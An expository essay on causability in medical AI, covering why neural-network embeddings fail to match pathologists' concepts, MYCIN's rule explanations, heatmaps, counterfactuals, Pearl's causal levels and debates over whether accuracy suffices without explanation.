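# Causability: why the embeddings of neural networks often fail to match human concepts, and what an explanation has to add

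## Embeddings, concepts and explanations

Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a particular person causal understanding of a result. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues introduced the term in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019) to distinguish it from explainability, a system's technical ability to show which parts of its input or model produced a result. The distinction matters most for neural networks. They are often the most accurate programs for reading medical images, but they represent an image as a long list of numbers that need not correspond to anything a doctor has a name for. An explanation that a doctor can use has to connect these numbers to things the doctor can recognise and reason about.

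### From a slide to a diagnosis

A liver biopsy is a sliver of tissue that a laboratory slices, stains and scans. The scan is stored as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for red, green and blue. Heinemann, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based quantification of NAFLD/NASH progression in human liver biopsies*, built a system that scores such scans for four features of fatty liver disease: fat in the cells, inflammation, ballooning (swollen liver cells) and fibrosis (scar tissue). They cut each scan into square tiles, 132 micrometres wide for the first three features and 395 for fibrosis, which is visible at a larger scale. A convolutional neural network then processed each tile.

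Such a network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to it. A layer near the top outputs a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is the tile's embedding. The last layer takes weighted sums of these numbers and converts them into a probability for each class, here each grade of fibrosis. In the liver system, an additional small network combined the results from all tiles into one score per biopsy.

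Training sets the weights through backpropagation, which compares the network's output with a pathologist's label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference, over many examples. The builders choose the architecture, the images and the labels, but nobody chooses what each number in the embedding stands for. It comes to stand for whatever helped to reduce the error, including errors on earlier, unrelated tasks. Heinemann and colleagues' fibrosis network classified 61.0% of validation tiles correctly when they trained it on liver tissue alone, and 79.4% when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large database of general photographs. Part of what the better network uses to grade scars therefore comes from photographs unrelated to livers.

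Many current systems move the embedding even further from human labels by using foundation models, large networks that researchers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) describes a common training method, DINO, whose objective includes no diagnoses or tissue names. Software takes two large and eight small crops from one tissue image. A "student" network receives all ten crops, and a "teacher" network receives only the two large ones. Training changes the student's weights until its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another.

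These foundation models produce long embeddings. *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides*, which compares such models on brain tumours, lists embeddings of 384 to 1,536 numbers per image patch. UNI2, trained on 200 million patches, produces 1,536. To get a diagnosis, researchers usually leave the foundation model unchanged and fit a simple model to its embeddings. *Separability of histopathology foundation model embeddings of stimulated Raman histology images*, for example, uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers into a probability, to tell subtypes of lung cancer apart.

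Accuracy alone gives no reason to expect any single axis of an embedding to match something a person can name, though one may. If $z$ is the embedding and $w$ the weights, the classifier computes $w^\top z + b$. If we replace $z$ with $Az$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and $w$ with $(A^{-1})^\top w$, every score stays the same, although each number in the new embedding is a weighted sum of the old ones.

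### What counts as a concept

A concept here is a category or quantity that a person can name, recognise in new cases and reason with. Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist what had been relevant in one liver biopsy with a diagnosis of steatohepatitis, fatty inflammation of the liver. The pathologist gave about a dozen findings. Fat filled an estimated 30% of the tissue. Cells near the centres of the lobules had swollen and contained Mallory-Denk bodies, which are clumps of abnormal protein, and white blood cells surrounded most of them. The tissue around the veins was slightly scarred. Each finding has a name, a place and a degree, and together they suggested a cause to the pathologist, who ended the written diagnosis by asking about a history of alcohol abuse.

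Concepts depend on the observer. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, separate the factors that produce an image from the concepts an observer uses to describe it. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that shaped the picture, and most people can see that an apple is red without knowing the biology that ripened it. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines a surface), which is meaningless to most patients.

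A machine may also pick up on distinctions that no expert has made. Networks can predict molecular properties of tumours from ordinary stained slides. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* that this works even for properties whose visible signs pathologists have not characterised. The tissue must therefore contain informative features that nobody has named yet.

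Giving a machine's output a familiar name does not make it match the human concept either. On test biopsies, the liver system's fibrosis scores agreed with the pathologists' at a kappa of 0.62, and its inflammation scores at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement arises because pathologists also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. For fat (steatosis), Heinemann and colleagues found that pathologists systematically overestimated the amount, so they trained the score on a separate computer measurement instead. That is probably an improvement, but the system's "steatosis" is now not quite the quantity a pathologist reports under that name.

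### MYCIN and the printed trace

Early artificial intelligence did not have this problem in the same form, because people wrote its symbols. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, identified bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of rules that the programmers had obtained from physicians. Under Rule 009, which is typical, a negative Gram stain and a round shape are strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that an organism is *Neisseria*.

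Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The programmers had composed every rule from 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could print any rule as a sentence. It also kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was trying: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, so an infection from outside the hospital would point to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN printed the next goal, which was to identify the organism. The user then typed HOW to check the premises. MYCIN listed Rule 027 for the oxygen finding. For the Gram stain, it printed "You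 said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

One can print every number in a 1,536-dimensional embedding and every weight in the network, but a person could not understand the printout. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues write in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) that a network's top-layer units are abstract and that humans cannot perceive them.

MYCIN's explanations were also incomplete, so it would be wrong to treat it as the standard that neural networks fall short of. William Clancey, a member of the project, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that when he tried to reuse MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, its explanation facility helped them surprisingly little. For example, one rule advised against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, but MYCIN did not contain the reason, which is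 that the drug deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he had known what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

A system can have readable symbols and a full record of its inference steps and still leave a reader without causal understanding. Clancey argued that a satisfying explanation has to connect to concepts the reader already holds. A demonstration program built on this idea restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule that linked alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms pass from the mouth and throat into the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible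 to infection. MYCIN was never used in routine clinical practice. Holzinger and colleagues suspect that the reasons were its stand-alone design and the labour of maintaining its rules.

### Explaining afterwards, or building it in

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be understood. LIME, a widely known method, fits a simple model, such as a short linear formula, that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case. The alternative is a model that is understandable by construction, such as a linear regression, a decision tree, or a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone.

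A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. A built-in explanation shows the parts that do the computing, but this helps only if those parts mean something to the reader, and Marconato and colleagues point out that a concept a network has learned under a familiar label can still carry unrelated information. Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 of an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks being more accurate and decision trees easier to explain. But they also cite a counterexample from medicine. Additive models, which sum the separate effects of each variable and of some pairs of variables, stayed readable on data from hundreds of thousands of patients and were nearly as accurate as the best opaque methods.

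like a tendency that some kinds of data escape.

### Heatmaps and the red sports car

For images, the most familiar post-hoc explanation is the heatmap, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple recipe. Suppose first that the score for a class $c$ were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. The size of each weight would then measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with

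$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives this derivative for every pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the map keeps only the largest absolute value. Bright spots are where a tiny change in the pixel would move the score most. Because the sign is discarded, the map does not show whether a change would raise or lower the score.

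Maps of this kind tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular remedy, Grad-CAM, which uses the grids of activity in a late layer of the network. It averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarser and has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

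Heatmaps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, though their network had been trained only on the names of the objects in each picture. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training included the locations.

A heatmap can leave open which concept a network responded to. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive", and the heatmap marks the pixels of the car. The network may have responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", and a sharper map would not settle which, because all three properties occupy the same pixels. The three hypotheses agree on this photograph but disagree about a green sports car, a red van or a red tomato, so a person who has only the map cannot predict the network's answer to any of these.

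The heatmaps for the liver biopsies are ambiguous in the same way. For bridging fibrosis, an advanced grade of scarring, Heinemann and colleagues found that the heatmaps highlighted elongated streaks of scar tissue, and they took this as confirmation that the network uses the correct structures. This is decent evidence that the network does not rely on some artefact elsewhere in the tile. But the streaks also take up the stain for collagen, the protein that scars consist of. A network that measured only the amount of stain could produce a very similar map, and it would misgrade tissue with plenty of collagen in another arrangement.

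Lazard and colleagues complain that heatmaps of pathology slides show which regions mattered for a prediction, but a pathologist must then work out by eye which feature of the tissue was responsible. They tried to automate that step by describing slides with words from a bank of 989 pathology terms. They scored the descriptions against references curated by pathologists, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they rated every term by its similarity to the image, the descriptions scored 0.11, about the same as random terms (0.09). When they instead selected a small number of terms jointly to reconstruct the slide's embedding, the score rose to 0.50. Embeddings can therefore be partly translated into words, but the method that failed also produced descriptions in the vocabulary of pathology, so that vocabulary alone doesn't show that a description is accurate.

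### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Even if the translation succeeds, learning that the network responded to ballooned cells does not tell the pathologist what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels, and Holzinger and colleagues attach a clinical question to each.

The lowest level is seeing, where a pathologist infers the probability of a disease from a feature in a tissue slide. This probability, $P(y \mid x)$ for disease $y$ given feature $x$, can be estimated from a large enough collection of past slides and diagnoses.

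The next level is doing, which covers questions such as whether a patient will recover if the doctor recommends a treatment. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $x$ deliberately and $z$ is what else is known about the patient. The difference from seeing matters in practice because, if doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who do not, even though the drug helps.

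The top level is imagining what would have happened under different conditions. To judge whether a drug cured a patient who took it and recovered, we have to ask what would have happened without it. This is written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have followed from $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ are what occurred. No hospital record contains the answer, because the patient's outcome without the drug was never observed, so we need a causal model to work it out.

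A network that learns to match images to diagnoses learns associations about patients, which is the level of seeing. A heatmap is easy to misread as causal evidence about the patient because it shows how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. That is an intervention on the network's input, and it doesn't show what would happen to the liver if the patient stopped drinking.

Evidence about explanations comes in two kinds. Experiments on a model can establish whether it relies on ballooned cells, while experiments on people can establish whether an explanation helps a given pathologist to understand, predict or decide. A printout of every weight would pass the first kind of test but fail the second. An explanation can also help people and still be wrong, as an example from Clancey shows. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis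 because bacteria eat glucose. This explanation is short, builds on common knowledge and helps students remember the rule. Biological research has since discredited it, but asking students how well they understood it would not have revealed the error.

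## How causability is defined and what the definition leaves open

### A measure modelled on usability

Usability measures how well people can use a product for some purpose. Holzinger and colleagues wanted a similar measure for explanations. By their definition, the causability of an explanation is the extent to which it brings a human expert to "a specified level of causal understanding" of a statement, and does so effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily for a stated context of use. The statement, such as a diagnosis, may come from a person or a machine.

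Holzinger and colleagues call an explanation effective if it describes the statement in adequate detail, efficient if it takes as little time and effort as possible, and satisfactory if it serves the user well in reaching a decision. They called for ways to measure all three qualities at each of Pearl's levels (seeing, doing and imagining), and soon proposed a ten-item questionnaire, the System Causability Scale.

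An explanation has causability only relative to a specified level of understanding and a specified context. A sentence about ballooned cells might be enough for a pathologist signing a report but far too little for a liver specialist choosing a treatment. Anyone who reports a causability score therefore has to say whom they asked and what those people were trying to decide.

None of the three criteria explicitly requires an explanation to be true, so the discredited story about glucose in the spinal fluid could meet all three. "Causal understanding" could be read as already implying truth, since nobody understands a disease by believing something false about it. That reading seems fair, but it means somebody has to check the explanation against the facts.

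### People's models and machines' models

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, put the idea into notation. A statement is a function of three things:

$$s = f(r, k, c).$$

Here $r$ stands for representations of some fact $u$ that nobody has observed directly, $k$ for existing knowledge and $c$ for context. For a liver biopsy, the letters mean quite different things on the human and the machine side:

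| | Pathologist | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations $r$ | Stained tissue under a microscope | Pixels of the scan, and the embedding |
| Knowledge $k$ | Training and experience, partly tacit | Whatever the algorithm and its trained weights contain |
| Context $c$ | The clinic where the pathologist makes the diagnosis | The hardware and software that run the network |
| Model $m$ | An account of how liver disease develops | Associations between images and labels |

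Ideally, the human model $m_h$ and the machine model $m_m$ would coincide and lead to the same true statement. Holzinger and colleagues give two reasons why this fails in practice. First, the truth about a diagnosis is not always well defined. Second, people's scientific models often describe causal mechanisms, whereas successful machine models mostly rely on correlation, similarity and distance.

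An explanation of a human statement already refers to $m_h$, so its causability raises no special difficulty. For a machine's statement, the paper requires either that the machine's model, $m_m$, is causal or that somebody defines a mapping between $m_m$ and $m_h$. (The paper prints $m_h$ in the first condition, but this is evidently a mistake, since it adds that most machine-learning algorithms don't meet that condition.) For most neural networks, causability therefore depends on the mapping.

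The notation is closer to a checklist than to a theory, because $f$ has no stated properties and nothing follows from the formula alone. It does make it easy to see that a network and a pathologist can both write "steatohepatitis", so that $s_h = s_m$, while $r$, $k$, $c$ and $m$ all differ. Accuracy measures whether their statements agree, so it is weak evidence that their models do.

In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) compares the mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. He thinks a good mapping is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the listener's prior knowledge and expectations also matter. He cites an encouraging case from Toronto, where a network turned tissue tiles from a collection of 840,000 into lists of 512 numbers. Some of the features it learned correlated with tissue structures that people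 had already described.

A correlation in one collection of slides is weak evidence that a mapping is sound. A number that rises with ballooning at one hospital might be following the depth of the stain, and the match would then fail at a hospital that stains more lightly. Holzinger gives no rule for telling a sound mapping from an accidental one. One candidate is concept alignment, which requires the machine's concept and the human one to change together in a way the person can predict.

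### What a heatmap of the liver would leave out

The pathologist who explained the liver biopsy to Holzinger and colleagues reported other findings besides fat, swollen cells and scars. The sample contained ten portal fields (the small areas where blood vessels and bile ducts run) that could be assessed. The lobules had kept their structure, and the liver cells lay in regular plates one cell thick. Inflammation had not spread beyond the portal fields, and the layer of liver cells bordering them was intact. A second stain, Berlin blue, showed slight deposits of iron.

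Suppose a network reaches the same diagnosis, and a heatmap correctly marks the fat droplets, the ballooned cells and the fine scars. Much of the pathologist's explanation would still be missing. Intact architecture counts against cirrhosis, which destroys it, but a heatmap can't mark the absence of damage. Its brightness can't convey that fat fills 30% of the tissue. White blood cells surround the ballooned cells, but a heatmap that marks both would look much the same if they were merely near each other. The iron is visible only on another slide. The pathologist's closing question about alcohol concerns the patient's life, not the image.

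The pathologist's own list also has a gap, because it contains hardly any causal claims. It does not explain how alcohol injures liver cells, or how the swelling, inflammation and scars are connected. Holzinger and colleagues place these connections in the expert's model of liver disease, in which each feature contributes "with different weights and causal relations". The list works as an explanation because its reader has a similar model and can fill in the missing causal links.

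It therefore matters which type of explanation they had in mind. They distinguish the explanations that physicians give each other in medical reports from those that teachers give students, and both from scientific explanations in the strict sense. Their paper concerns only explanations between colleagues. This makes the machine's task easier than the word "causal" suggests, since a colleague may need only a list of correct findings, each with its place and degree. A student would get little from such a list, as Clancey discovered with MYCIN's rules. Leaving the causal links to the reader is also risky, because if the network reached its answer in some other way, the doctor will supply links that played no part in it.

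### A property of a person or of an explanation

Holzinger and colleagues call causability a property of a person and explainability a property of a system. In 2021, Holzinger again described causability as a property of human intelligence. This does not fit the definition of causability, which is the extent to which an explanation succeeds with a person. Causability in this sense is not a property of the person, just as the usability of a ticket machine is not a property of the traveller.

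*See What I Mean?* (2025), which presents a cognitive model of how people take in explanations, distinguishes more carefully between understandability, which is a property of the explanation, and understanding, which is the mental result in the user. Causability, as defined, is best read as a relation between an explanation, a person, a statement and a context of use, so the score may change if any of these changes.

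Whether causability belongs to the person or to the explanation affects what people do about a poor score. The first would call for training the doctor, and the second for redesigning the display. A study can separate the two by showing both heatmaps and written findings to comparable specialists, but not by showing heatmaps to students and written findings to specialists.

"Understanding" also needs a definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) notes that no uniform definition exists and adopts one based on abilities: a member of a target group understands something if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it, ranging from recognising the content to designing it. Researchers can test abilities, but "one or more" sets a low bar. A doctor who recognised that a map marks ballooned cells would qualify even if she could predict nothing about the network. Holzinger's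 wording requires a specified level, which avoids this problem if someone specifies that level. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* names an ability suited to clinical use: the pathologist should be able to make an informed decision on whether to rely on the system, particularly when the two disagree.

### Understanding the model or the disease

The phrase "causal understanding" is ambiguous in a way that is harder to resolve. It could mean understanding what caused the machine to produce the statement $s$, or what caused the fact $u$ that the statement is about. Holzinger and colleagues want doctors to understand the causality of learned representations, which concerns the model, but they also want an answer to whether a treatment cured the patient, which concerns the disease.

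An explanation can be true of a model's output and still mislead people about the world. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict who will die of pneumonia. A neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general, because hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowers their risk. "Asthma reduced this patient's score" would be a true explanation of the network's output, but a doctor who took it as a fact about pneumonia might send home somebody who needs intensive care.

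An explanation can also make sense to a doctor without being true of the system. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise traces of a device used in an emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. If someone had attached a sentence about cloudy patches in the lung to its output, the sentence might have been medically sound, but a doctor would have learned nothing true about the system from it. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* warns that someone could deliberately win trust this way, with an explanation that attributes a decision to an irrelevant but acceptable feature.

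An explanation could be required to give understanding only of the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that doctors who can predict how a change in the input would change the output have some causal understanding of the system, even if the explanation only approximates its workings. It notes that scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network uses. The two positions are partly compatible, because the heatmap of the red sports car doesn't make such predictions possible, while a better approximation might. But even a doctor who could make them for the pneumonia network would know only that asthma lowers the score. She would also need to know about hospitals and lungs to decide what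 to do for the patient.

### Three dimensions and ten named inputs

According to Holzinger and colleagues, people can directly understand images, text and other representations of up to three dimensions, but they cannot directly understand embeddings because these lie in abstract vector spaces with more than three. If that were right, the only obstacle would be how many numbers an embedding contains.

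The claim confuses the number of dimensions in a display with the number of quantities it shows. A picture on a screen is two-dimensional, but a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The pathologist's procedure for reading a liver biopsy covers more than twenty features, from the quality of the stain to the state of the central veins, and most have several possible values. A completed form is therefore a point in a space of more than twenty dimensions, and pathologists read such descriptions as part of their job.

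A linear score with ten named inputs makes the same point more exactly:

$$S = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}.$$

Nobody can picture a flat surface in this space, but a reader can still understand the score by taking the inputs one at a time. If $x_3$ is blood pressure and rises by one unit while the other inputs stay fixed, the score rises by $w_3$, whatever the values of the other inputs. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller give a similar example themselves. They had a doctor rate the Framingham tool, which estimates the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and two measures of cholesterol. The doctor gave it 5 out of 5 for having understood the explanations. One doctor's rating is weak evidence about doctors in general, but it is enough to counter a claim that more than three dimensions cannot be understood.

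The trouble begins when the axes lose their names, and for that two dimensions are enough. Let $a$ be a patient's age in decades above 50 and $h$ the patient's cholesterol above some normal value, and let an invented risk score be $S = 2a + h$. Now replace the two inputs by $p = a + h$ and $q = a - h$. The score becomes

$$S = 1.5p + 0.5q,$$

and it takes the same value for every patient as before. But if $q$ has gone up, the patient may be older or may have lower cholesterol, and the first raises the risk while the second lowers it. Medicine has no word for $q$ and no experience with it.

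So unnamed axes are an obstacle even when there are few dimensions, and ten dimensions can still be readable if their axes are named. Length still matters somewhat, because a formula with 1,536 named inputs would be too long to follow, and inputs that interact cannot be read one at a time. Holzinger and colleagues come closer to the cause of the difficulty when they also list undocumented, previously unknown input features among the things people cannot understand, and compare them to Chinese text for a reader who knows only English.

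### What-if questions and causes

Later authors have mostly accepted the definition but disagreed about what would satisfy it. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, see counterfactuals as the most promising route to causability. In their standard example, the explanation for a refused loan is that the bank would have granted it if the applicant's income had been above $15,000. They say a system meant to promote causability should also rest on a formal theory of causality, adapt to its user, answer follow-up questions (such as how the explanation changes when a doctor learns that the patient has a fever) and attach domain knowledge to its features.

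Of the 25 counterfactual algorithms that Chou and colleagues compared, only one used a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, and it had to assume part of that model. They conclude that the others find correlations and may give users biased or wrong explanations. They also cite experiments by Zheng and colleagues that complicate their own proposal. Causal information improved the decisions of people without prior knowledge of the task but did not help those who had such knowledge. This may be a problem for the definition of causability, which is about experts, though the experiments tested decisions and the definition concerns understanding.

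Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, help to explain why a method can produce counterfactuals and still say nothing about causes. They note that causability is not causality, and that "counterfactual" has two meanings. In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's prediction. In symbols, it is the solution $x'$ of

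$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. In the theory of causation, a counterfactual is about what would have happened in the world, for example how comfortable a flat would have been if its owner had left the heating off.

In the liver example, the two can differ completely. An algorithm might find that the network would have withheld its diagnosis if fat had filled 4% of the tissue instead of 30%, with everything else unchanged, which is a fact about $f$. Working out what the biopsy would have looked like if the patient had never drunk requires a causal model in which drinking affects fat, swelling, inflammation and scars together. The resulting slide may look nothing like the algorithm's $x'$, which has 4% fat but all the other damage and may not match any real patient's slide.

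Boge and Mosig also argue that a counterfactual explanation could be tested by experiment in principle but not in practice, because nobody can produce a patient whose tissue differs in just the suggested way. They propose treating an explanation as a hypothesis about the real sample and testing it with further experiments on that sample. If a heatmap is supposed to mark tumour, for instance, a laboratory can stain the tissue for known cancer genes and check whether the stained areas match the bright ones, or cut out the bright areas with a laser and look for mutations.

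Their proposal is also a criticism of any measure that relies on experts' judgement. They argue that an expert's approval doesn't settle whether a scientific explanation is right, and that explanations of AI should meet the same standard. Causability's greatest weakness here is that none of its three criteria tests whether an explanation is true. But a laboratory test can't replace causability, because a hypothesis about mutations might survive every experiment and still be unusable for a pathologist with forty slides to read in a morning.

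### Several kinds of cause in medicine

Holzinger and colleagues arrange causal questions on Pearl's three levels, as if causal understanding were one thing that people have more or less of. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that medicine uses several models of causation, with the choice depending on the task. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, whom they discuss, hold that a causal claim needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism that could produce it. Ren Zong Qiu says most diseases arise from a "web of causation", in which genes, environment and behaviour interact. Kenneth Schaffner argues that something can be a cause even if it only makes an outcome more probable.

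An emergency physician looks for an immediate cause she can change at once, while specialists in preventive medicine look for distant ones, such as diet or inherited risk, across a population. Mattioli and Pelillo infer that different tasks need different explanations. A list of influential features may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a mechanism or a counterfactual.

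This means that "a specified level" does not describe understanding fully enough. Two doctors may both understand a case of fatty liver well, but one knows how fat damages a cell and the other knows which change of habits would help most patients. Neither kind of knowledge is simply a higher level of the other. This does not refute the definition, which already leaves the context of use open, and Pearl's methods can represent webs of many causes.

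The distinction that Carloni and colleagues draw is a problem for Mattioli and Pelillo's preferred example, a pneumonia detector that shows the user a minimally altered chest X-ray that would have received the opposite diagnosis. Mattioli and Pelillo rate this well above a heatmap because it shows which changes are sufficient to alter the output. The altered X-ray does help the user understand the detector, but it is not evidence about what would clear the patient's lungs, so it does not meet their own demand that explanations support intervention.

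### Whether reliable performance is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without causal explanations and should not demand them of machines. As *The Deception of Certainty* summarises his case, doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they work, and some therapies based on plausible causal theories turned out to be wrong. A clinician's judgement may also be as opaque to colleagues as a network's output. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than theory, and that accuracy should take priority over explanations. On this view, a blanket preference for readable models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" because it can lead to deaths.

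Holzinger and colleagues concede that experts often cannot explain their own decisions and that many problems may not always need explanations. Holzinger also rejects the advice to use only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, because doctors would have to give up the best-performing systems. Causability is a measure, so people can still use a system whose causability they find low.

Boge and Mosig give the most substantial reply, comparing lithium with the cure for scurvy. James Lind showed in a trial, published in 1753, that lemons cure the disease, but people kept disputing the remedy for well over a century. Boiled juice did not work, nor did juice that had touched copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. Nobody could explain why until chemists identified vitamin C. Boge and Mosig conclude that a proven effect without an explanation remains fragile, because users cannot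 tell when it will fail.

The history also supports London. Nobody acted on Lind's result for half a century, and sailors who had eaten fresh lemons in that time would have recovered without any theory of vitamins. But without an explanation, they could not foresee the exceptions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues in a related rebuttal that people often assume a drug's measured effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A defender of London can answer that each hospital should then test the model on its own patients. That is sound advice, and testing would catch a general drop in accuracy, but it might miss a failure on a rare kind of patient.

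Other replies concern what doctors owe patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a physician who cannot explain a decision gives less effective and less respectful care, even if the machine is reliable. He would allow opaque systems for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the physician can confirm independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when a system helps allocate scarce medical resources. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that designers must take this into account. London's examples do not answer the argument from fairness, because a patient who is refused a transplant can ask for reasons that a patient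 helped by lithium does not need.

Accuracy also gives limited guidance when doctor and system disagree. Suppose that there are only two possible diagnoses, a network is correct on 95% of slides and a pathologist on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14% of slides. The network will be right in about two thirds of these cases ($0.095/0.14 \approx 68\%$) and the pathologist in the rest. An explanation is useful here if it helps the pathologist recognise some of the cases where she is right. If it doesn't, she will make fewer mistakes by always following the network.

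## Mathematical arguments for a mismatch

A pathologist could read an embedding directly if training produced one number for each of her concepts. Several mathematical arguments explain why training need not do this. They make different assumptions about the network, the data and the reader, so one argument can apply to a network even if another does not.

### Rotating an embedding

Rotation is one of the changes of axes that a linear classifier's weights can compensate for. Suppose a network describes a liver biopsy with two numbers, 1.0 for fat and 0.2 for inflammation, and computes a severity score as 2 × fat + 1 × inflammation, which gives 2.2. Somebody now rotates the embedding by 45 degrees. With $f$ for fat and $i$ for inflammation, the two units become

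$$u_1 = \frac{f+i}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{i-f}{\sqrt2},$$

so they read 0.85 and −0.57. The same rotation changes the weights from 2 and 1 to 2.12 and −0.71. The score is now $2.12 \times 0.85 + 0.71 \times 0.57$, which is still 2.2 apart from rounding.

The two networks therefore fit the training labels equally well. Many training methods also penalise large weights, usually by the sum of their squares, but that sum is 5 for both networks. A pathologist would find a single rotated unit as hard to interpret as a mixture of age and cholesterol, because the first unit's value is 0.85 both for this fatty liver and for an inflamed liver with fat at 0.2 and inflammation at 1.0.

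The rotation destroys no information, because anyone who knows the rotation can recover the fat as $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2 = 1.0$. The argument therefore concerns single units, and the embedding as a whole may still contain both concepts.

The argument also assumes that the operations on both sides of the embedding are linear, and in many layers they aren't. A common non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, one unit at a time. It would leave the original embedding unchanged but turn the rotated one into 0.85 and 0, and the score would drop to 1.8. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that its axes differ from other directions. They say this applies to the units of convolutional networks, but not to word embeddings. A privileged basis makes training somewhat more likely to line features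 up with units, but it doesn't guarantee that they will line up or that the features are ones a pathologist would choose.

The training procedure can break the symmetry as well. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. If the starting weights are rotated, gradient descent follows the same path, rotated, but Adam follows a different one because it squares each entry of the gradient, and the result depends on the axes. Singh trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that started as the same function but in rotated coordinates. Under Adam they began to differ at the first step, and by the end of training their attention matrices differed by 56%.

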